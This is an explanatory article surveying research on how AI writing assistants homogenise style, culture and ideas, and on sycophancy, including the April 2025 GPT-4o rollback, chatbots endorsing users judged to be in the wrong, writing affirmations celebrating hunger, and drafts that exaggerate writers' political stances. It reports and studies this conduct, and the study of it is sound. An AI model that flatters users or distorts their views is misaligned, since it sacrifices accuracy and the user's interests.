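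Writing style carries information that the writer never states. To test how much of it remains after rewriting, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose age, gender, political party, personality, empathy or moral values they knew. They trained classifiers to infer these traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell by six percentage points.

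Six points may sound minor, but the classifiers were not very accurate to begin with. For age group, F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, when random guessing would score 0.244. As a share of what the classifier had achieved beyond guessing, the loss was

(0.351 − 0.260) / (0.351 − 0.244) = 0.85, or 85%

The same calculation gives a loss of 36% for gender, 42% for political party and 52% for moral values. Some of this information may still be in the texts in a different form, because the classifiers learned only from human writing and might do better after training on rewrites. But most human readers also learned to judge people from human writing, so they may miss it too.

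Rewriting made the classifiers more likely to label an author as older or male. In political speeches, it also made them more likely to label the speaker as a Democrat, even when the speaker was a Republican. The models may have changed the speeches' positions or only replaced words that Republicans tend to use. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting also weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion, but words for negative emotions still indicated neuroticism.

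Losing these cues can protect people, since an employer or a government could use them to discriminate. It can also do harm, because psychologists use language to detect depression and suicidal thoughts. And a school board reading polished comments would find it harder to notice that most came from older residents with no children at either school.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

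AI help can also make one group's writing more like another's. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest to write without them. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

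Unlike the slanted assistants in the opinion experiments, this one was not told to favour anything, but its default suggestions were still noticeably Western. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant writing alone chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of those with suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 essays written without suggestions and 16 of 36 written with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

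Indian participants took an average of 53% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. The average embedding similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). Essays within each country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

Agarwal and colleagues tested which country's writing had moved towards the other's by comparing essays written with AI suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small. The results are also less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations when the essays come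 from only 118 people and each appears in many pairs.

As a partial check, a classifier tried to tell whether an Indian or an American had written each essay. It was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That figure is rough because there were so few emails, but little of the difference remained, since always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The emails matter because their topic was not culturally specific. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

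The essays on festivals and food show the kind of detail that can disappear when people write with AI suggestions. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could also describe Christmas. An essay on biryani written without suggestions specified the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so nobody knows what the assisted writers would have written alone.

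### Gains for people writing in a second language

The suggestions also helped Indian participants, most of whom probably had a first language other than English. With them, Indians finished tasks 35% faster, in about 180 seconds on average instead of 278, and Americans 30% faster. But Indians gained less speed than Americans from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in a slightly larger share of their tasks.

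Some writers may want their texts to sound more like everyone else's. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of their authors' native languages. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts from before and after language models became available. The paper calls this an upper bound on current practice, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use such tools selectively. A researcher who worries that reviewers will mark down foreign-sounding English would welcome even the full effect.

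Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write about politics with and without AI, then asked other people to guess what each writer was like. With AI help, the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high, and writers also seemed better educated and richer.

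Writers can get these benefits without losing content. The participant who wrote about Diwali said "I used to worship goddess Laxmi", apparently describing something they still do. An editor could change this to "I worship" without changing the details about the goddess, the lamps and the cows.

### Better stories and fewer ideas

Two older experiments raised the concern that AI could help individual writers while reducing the variety of their ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, people wrote short stories, some with access to story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative. But these stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma,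 because each writer has a reason to use the model but the group then produces a narrower range of stories.

To find the source of the similarity, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays for *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* The writers produced a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, raising the average overlap between their main points from 0.154 to 0.166. It also reduced the share of distinct points in the whole collection.

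The increase came almost entirely from text that InstructGPT supplied. Phrases that participants typed themselves were as varied with a model as without one, so Padmakumar and He were fairly optimistic about the model's influence on writers. In 2026, Bhat's team reanalysed the social media experiment and found less reassuring evidence. Participants were more likely to write about a topic in their own words after seeing a suggestion on it. The two results are compatible, because people may keep their own phrasing while taking up the model's topics.

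### How training on ratings narrows a model's output

Training on human ratings can reduce variety even if no rater dislikes it. Raters never see the thousands of answers that a model gives to different people, so they cannot penalise it for giving everybody the same one. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the standard method, the ideal result of this training is

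new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β determines how closely the language model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that it originally opened parents' comments by thanking the board 50% of the time, by stating a worry 30% of the time, and with a question 20% of the time. If β is 1 and the reward model scores thanks two points higher than the other openings, the first probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the model thanks the board 88% of the time, states a worry 7% of the time and asks a question 5% of the time. A preference that most raters might share has almost eliminated two acceptable openings.

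People may not share the preference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about which was better. A reward model can therefore favour one of two answers that people consider equally good, and training will make the language model favour it too.

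The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 fits this explanation. InstructGPT's alternative suggestions overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 compared with 0.11). But the two models also differed in other ways, so feedback training may not account for the whole gap.

### Similar answers from different models

People who use models from different companies may still end up with similar text, because the models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, and focused their main results on 25 of the models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising"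 in descriptions of an iPhone case, and two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

Jiang's team compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed some of the original answers, looking at pairs that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So some of the apparent convergence is real, but much of it comes from answering the same request.

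Jiang and colleagues had also reported that when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into two groups, one centred on a river and the other on a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and no other comparison appeared in as many as a fifth. The answers were still very repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned the comparison with models because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

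It has therefore not been shown that the models' responses to these requests vary less than people's. The evidence that assistants make people's writing more alike doesn't depend on that comparison, because the experiments with stories and essays compared people who wrote with an assistant to people who wrote without one.

### When AI adds variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seeing many AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, they saw example ideas, of which none, a few or many came from ChatGPT. The rest came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could spread from one person to the next. With many AI examples,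 variety also grew faster, but the ideas were no more creative. A few AI examples made no clear difference.

This result may differ from the short-story experiment's because the comparison groups were different. Doshi and Hauser compared assisted writers with people working alone. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people without AI saw one another's ideas and may have copied them, and ChatGPT's ideas may have interrupted that copying. Participants also had to come up with a short idea of their own, whereas a person using a chatbot can have it write the text. AI may therefore add variety to a group that already shares ideas and reduce it among people who would otherwise work independently.

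The wording of a request matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues worded a request for metaphors in several ways, such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and more answers could not be classified. Better prompts may make a model repeat its most common idea less often without giving it many new ones.

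*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 student essays on six features of their structure. AI revision improved the essays and made them more alike on some features, but they varied more in how many perspectives they considered. Revision with one prompt made the essays vary less in depth of argument, while a more specific prompt to the same model made them vary more. The study relied on a language model's evaluations, which the researchers have not yet checked against those of human experts, and it did not observe students in real conversations with AI. Even so, the results give good reason not to assume that a given model will always make writing more alike.

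### Whether opinions converge

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues offers the most direct evidence about opinions. In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time. More than 10,000 readers rated both versions on 29 attributes without knowing that AI might be involved.

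Ratings of the AI versions varied less than ratings of the writers' own text on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of writers' perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, mainly because AI made hesitant writers sound more confident. Writers who had seemed relatively unconfident in their own words gained 18.3 points, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Noise in the ratings would produce some of this difference in gains, because a paragraph that readers happened to underrate would tend to score higher in any second version, but it would not explain the smaller overall spread.

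Yet the AI versions also made writers' political positions seem more extreme, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100. This amplification moves supporters and opponents of a proposal further apart. If mild positions moved most, as the pattern for confidence suggests, people on the same side would also sound more alike. A reader of many such texts would see fewer doubtful or lukewarm opinions than the writers themselves had expressed.

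In the trial on money and happiness, by contrast, heavy users of a chatbot more often produced neutral essays. This may be because some participants asked for an essay without giving an opinion, whereas the models in Röttger's study always received at least a rating of the writer's agreement, which gave them a side to argue. Models may move many people's texts towards the same neutral position when they have to supply the opinion, but argue an opinion more firmly than the writer would when they are given one. Either effect could occur alongside the shared shifts towards one side that Tsirtsis's team found in social media posts.

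## When the assistant writes what the user wants to hear

A ghostwriting model has to take its user's side, since a complaint letter that defended the company would be useless. Agreement or flattery becomes sycophancy when it sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. A model can write a one-sided letter without being sycophantic, because it can argue a customer's case to the company while telling the customer that the case is weak.

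### One complaint, three letters

Suppose a customer paid £120 for a washing machine repair. The engineer came a day late, and within a week the machine was leaking again. The customer is annoyed but not furious, and wants a free second repair. They also tell the model that they moved the machine after the repair, which may have loosened a hose.

A faithful draft would include the dates, the new leak and a request for a free repair. An inflated draft would include an accusation of "shocking negligence" by the company, a description of a ruined kitchen and a threat to sue. A softened draft would include thanks to the engineer and a tentative request for another look, but no mention of the cost. This is a move towards neutral, like the one seen in heavy chatbot users' essays in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues.

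If the customer then asks, "I've got a strong case, haven't I?", and the model says yes without mentioning the moved machine, the model is being sycophantic, no matter how faithful the letter is. Whether the model should raise the problem without being asked is a separate question about how far it should follow its user.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a paper on measuring chatbots' political stance, uses a similar distinction to label requests. A request for text the user will use counts as writing assistance, even when it is "heavily loaded or one-sided", while "do you think..." asks for the chatbot's own view. In practice, users can confuse the two. For example, a customer who reads "I am legally entitled to a free repair" in a draft may take it as the model's legal opinion.

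A model could write letters for two quarrelling neighbours that faithfully present each side's view, but it could not honestly tell them both that they were right. *When the market asks no price* cites a test called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases.

Agreement that a user would get anyway tells them almost nothing. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot will probably agree either way. For the customer's question, the rule for updating a belief is

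odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of hearing "strong" if the case is strong / chance of hearing "strong" if it is weak)

Suppose the model labels 95% of strong cases strong, but also 90% of weak ones. A customer who sees a 50% chance that their case is strong should raise that estimate only to 51% when the model labels it strong. If they wrongly believe the model labels only 30% of weak cases strong, they will raise it to 76%, and may send a more aggressive letter than the facts justify.

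### How training on approval produces agreement

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then repeated each request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive than the originals.

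The assistants praised the same text more when users said they liked it or had written it, and less when users said they disliked it. This matters to anyone who asks a model whether their draft is good, because telling the model they wrote it indicates which answer would please them.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, using GPT-4 to label the answers on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

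Training can turn a small preference into a large one. If people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, a standard reward model gives it a score advantage of

ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

The formula used earlier to show how training favours one opening for parents' comments also applies here. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.24 / β), and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 56% of the time afterwards if β were 1, and 92% if β were 0.1. Real training combines many signals, some of which push the other way.

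The evidence from real training was mixed. One kind of sycophancy, biased feedback, increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 on its preference model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. On 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

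People may also prefer an agreeing answer because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of preference data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
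|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that raters generally reward flattery. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. But in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users on an open website, the preference for agreement was far stronger on invalid moral claims than overall. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to the thumbs-up button in a commercial chatbot.

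Sycophancy can also arise when an AI judge replaces the human raters. The same researchers had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests after training on instructions that emphasised such values, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to show this effect. When they chose values at random, emphasising them sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement and sometimes to less.

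### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT began uncritically praising almost any idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

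*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT wrote them in the first person. A text can therefore express a user's stated view faithfully and still be sycophantic, if the model ignores clear signs that the text will harm the user.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several adjustments, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One adjustment added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

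OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the trial.

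In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, heard from undergraduates that their friends were using AI for relationship advice and to draft breakup texts, according to WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026). If a model assures someone that they did nothing wrong and then writes their message, the message may match their opinion only because the model's advice changed that opinion.

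Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and the community said they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements describing deception, illegal acts and other harmful conduct.

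Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship:

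| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, sycophantic minus critical | Willingness to repair, sycophantic minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats about real conflicts, which most resemble ordinary use. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human rather than an AI significantly changed these two ratings.

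These experiments studied conversation rather than ghostwriting, but one result concerns text. Participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. No model drafted the letters, so the advice alone had changed what people wrote.

Every participant in the experiments received advice, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. Similar reactions had helped persuade OpenAI to release its GPT-4o update.

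### Political attitudes and other decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations with AI, involving 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given neither instruction, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

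Participants became more extreme and more certain after talking to the validating chatbots, and less so after talking to the challenging ones. They considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out in its summary of the study that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes.

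The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of validation and information. Some chatbots gave facts for one side, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. No one in these experiments asked for a draft, but this result may well apply to ghostwriting, because a persuasive letter is usually a one-sided selection of facts, and its sender reads it at least once.

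Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice from an ordinary chatbot can bring people's decisions closer together. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone or talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people apart.

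This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentioned some facts and objections that people had overlooked. The findings don't contradict Cheng's, because these decisions involved less pride than a quarrel with a friend does, and the comparison was with no advice, whereas Cheng's was with criticism. The benefit is less certain to extend to ghostwriting. A chatbot advising the customer about the washing machine may mention the loose hose, but would normally leave it out of a letter to the repair company.

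### Memory and the user's politics

Many assistants now store details about their users or draw on past conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. They then tested five models, with and without information about a student, on ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

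A short memory profile of the student increased the share of answers that found no fault with the user by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The share did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. The full conversations had much smaller effects of 12, 2 and 4 points on the first three models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused part of the increase.

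For politics, the researchers asked two of the models to explain one policy the government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the models the students' past conversations made no difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics, the conversations brought its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views.

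Mirroring of this kind isn't always a fault in a ghostwriting model. If the parent writing to the school board has already told the assistant what they think of the merger, using that information would help the letter reflect their views. The danger is that the model will fill in views the parent never expressed. For example, it might infer from past chats that the parent is a liberal and write a typical liberal opinion of the merger, when the parent has only ever mentioned the bus ride.

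Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer and older models on 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Without personal information, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

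Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. An angry customer may therefore be less likely to hear that their complaint is weak. The test used invented users, and developers have since released newer models than the latest it covered (Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In a separate comparison of 54 models, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

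### Drafts that go further than the writer

The best evidence on drafts themselves comes from Röttger and colleagues. In their study, readers thought the AI versions expressed more extreme political positions than the writers' own paragraphs. The writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, they gave an average rating of only 35 out of 100.

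The writers may not have noticed the exaggeration, or may have accepted it in return for clearer prose. It's also possible that their own paragraphs understated their opinions and the AI versions were closer to what they believed. The main comparison can't rule this out, because it compares the AI versions with what the writers wrote, not with what they believed. It shows that the AI versions exaggerated what people wrote, and they probably also exaggerated what people thought.

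A tweet from the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues is easier to judge. The writer said that liberals did not like Donald Trump's rise in the polls and used a campaign slogan as a hashtag. When asked to improve the tweet, the model Ministral 3 8B wrote that Americans "keep choosing him to lead" and added a promise of a bright future built on "shared dreams, values, and victory". The writer was plainly a supporter, but had made none of these claims.

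Röttger and colleagues tried several remedies. They recruited a new group of 669 writers and showed some of them a warning, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. With another 769 writers, they added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance, but this did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

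Giving the model more of the writer's own text seems to help. Across 20 scales, including clarity, friendliness and extremity, readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had received only a numerical rating of the writer's agreement, and by 4.8 points when it had rewritten the writer's full paragraph. For the washing machine complaint, a rough draft would probably be a better starting point than "write an angry letter".

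The researchers also trained reward models on readers' ratings and used these models to select drafts that distorted the writer's stance less. This reduced the exaggeration, but users became less willing to accept the drafts. Other readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found the text more persuasive, when the AI had distorted more. Training a writing tool on how often people accept its drafts could therefore make it exaggerate more, much as thumbs-up ratings seem to have made GPT-4o more flattering. It isn't known whether approval caused the exaggeration in the models Röttger's team tested, since a general tendency to write confidently could produce the same result.

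## Reviews, speeches and personal messages written by AI

Some texts are valuable because they express a particular person's judgement or feeling. An editor asks a scientist to review a paper to learn what that scientist thinks of it, and an apology matters because the sender is sorry. If a model supplies the judgement or feeling, the text may be accurate and well written but still not give the reader what they wanted. A complaint about a washing machine, by contrast, can be effective whoever drafted it, provided the facts are right.

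### Peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, other researchers score it and list its strengths and weaknesses. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes these reviews. Pangram, the detection company, ran its software on all the reviews for the 2026 conference. The software classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half, according to the company's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025).

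ICLR lets reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar. A reviewer who has one write the whole review may breach the conference's code of ethics, partly because they would be presenting an outside opinion as their own. Senior researchers in the field can see who wrote each review, which gives reviewers reason to be careful and to hide their use of AI.

As a check, Pangram ran the software on reviews from the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and the software classed none as fully AI-generated. Few of the 15,899 are therefore likely to have been written entirely by humans. The check is weaker evidence that the software can distinguish a heavily edited review from a generated one. A reviewer might read the paper closely, note six objections and have a model turn them into prose. Because the software examines only the wording, it could class that review as fully AI-generated even though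 the judgement was the reviewer's own.

### Higher scores and different criteria

Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 of these reviews, two for each of 9,000 papers. Pangram had classed one review in each pair as entirely human and the other as entirely AI-generated. According to the abstract, the AI reviews gave scores "a full point higher", but the averages in the results, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives almost the same averages for the whole set of reviews, 4.4 and 4.1, so the 0.3 gap is probably right.

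The researchers then used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise its clarity, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, or how well a method copes with larger problems.

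These are relative differences. About 17% of human reviews listed clarity as a strength, compared with roughly 12% of AI reviews. AI reviews tend to be longer, which may partly explain why they mention reproducibility more often. But longer reviews should also mention clarity more often, and they mentioned it less. Perhaps this is because a model can read a confusing paper with little effort, while a human reviewer has to struggle through it.

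### What pairing the reviews can and cannot rule out

Pairing reviews of the same paper removes one obvious alternative explanation. Suppose that a score is a simple sum:

score = quality of the paper + generosity of the reviewer + effect of using AI

When the researchers subtract the human score from the AI score for the same paper, its quality cancels out:

difference = difference in generosity + effect of using AI

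This matters because papers varied in ways that affected their scores. Emi found, for example, that papers containing more AI-generated text received lower scores. If human reviewers had happened to get more of those papers, the average score they gave would have been lower for reasons unrelated to how they wrote their reviews.

Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so any difference in generosity between the two groups won't average out. Those who had AI write their reviews may have been busier or less sure of the subject, and might have given kinder scores anyway. Emi argues that these reviewers must have outsourced their judgement as well as the writing, because the two groups' average scores would have matched if AI had only rephrased the reviewers' own opinions. That follows only if both groups would have given the same average scores without AI. Comparing AI-written and unaided reviews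 by the same person would give stronger evidence, and random assignment, which the same researchers used in their essay trial, would be stronger still.

Detector errors could bias the comparison in either direction. If the detector mislabelled reviews at random, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. If it tended to label bland, approving human reviews as AI-written, it would create a gap where none existed, though the 2022 check makes many such errors unlikely. The sample is also somewhat uncertain, because one caption in the paper describes the reviews as chosen for being about language models and doesn't mention pairs. There is good evidence that the two kinds of review differ, but weaker evidence that AI changed what any reviewer concluded.

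Even a sound AI review gives authors little they couldn't get themselves, since many already ask a model for criticism before they submit. Emi also cites the economist Alex Imas's point that checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. ICLR's response concentrates on errors that are easier to prove. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the conference may reject the submissions of reviewers whose reviews contain false claims or invented references. A reviewer who submits a model's opinion without such mistakes runs much less risk.

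### Speeches in parliament

Politicians often read out other people's words. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith's name for AI), complains that Canadian members of parliament rely on talking points from their leaders' offices and that backbenchers sometimes deliver speeches civil servants wrote. A speech drafted by a model may therefore be no less the politician's own than one from the party office, as long as the model has access to the party's position.

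The first AI-written speech in the British Parliament was a demonstration. In December 2022 the Conservative MP Luke Evans read out a passage with a quotation attributed to Churchill. When a Labour member asked whether Evans or an AI had written it, Evans replied that ChatGPT had put it together, according to the official record, Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022). Evans later told PoliticsHome, in *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, that it would be worrying if anyone were to "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer".

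The Economist estimated that, by September 2026, AI had helped to compose about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates. The share was higher in the House of Lords than in the Commons, and about a fifth in the Canadian and Australian parliaments. The article appeared in Croatian translation as Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). Ritchie and Baxter's *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports that The Economist used Pangram's detector.

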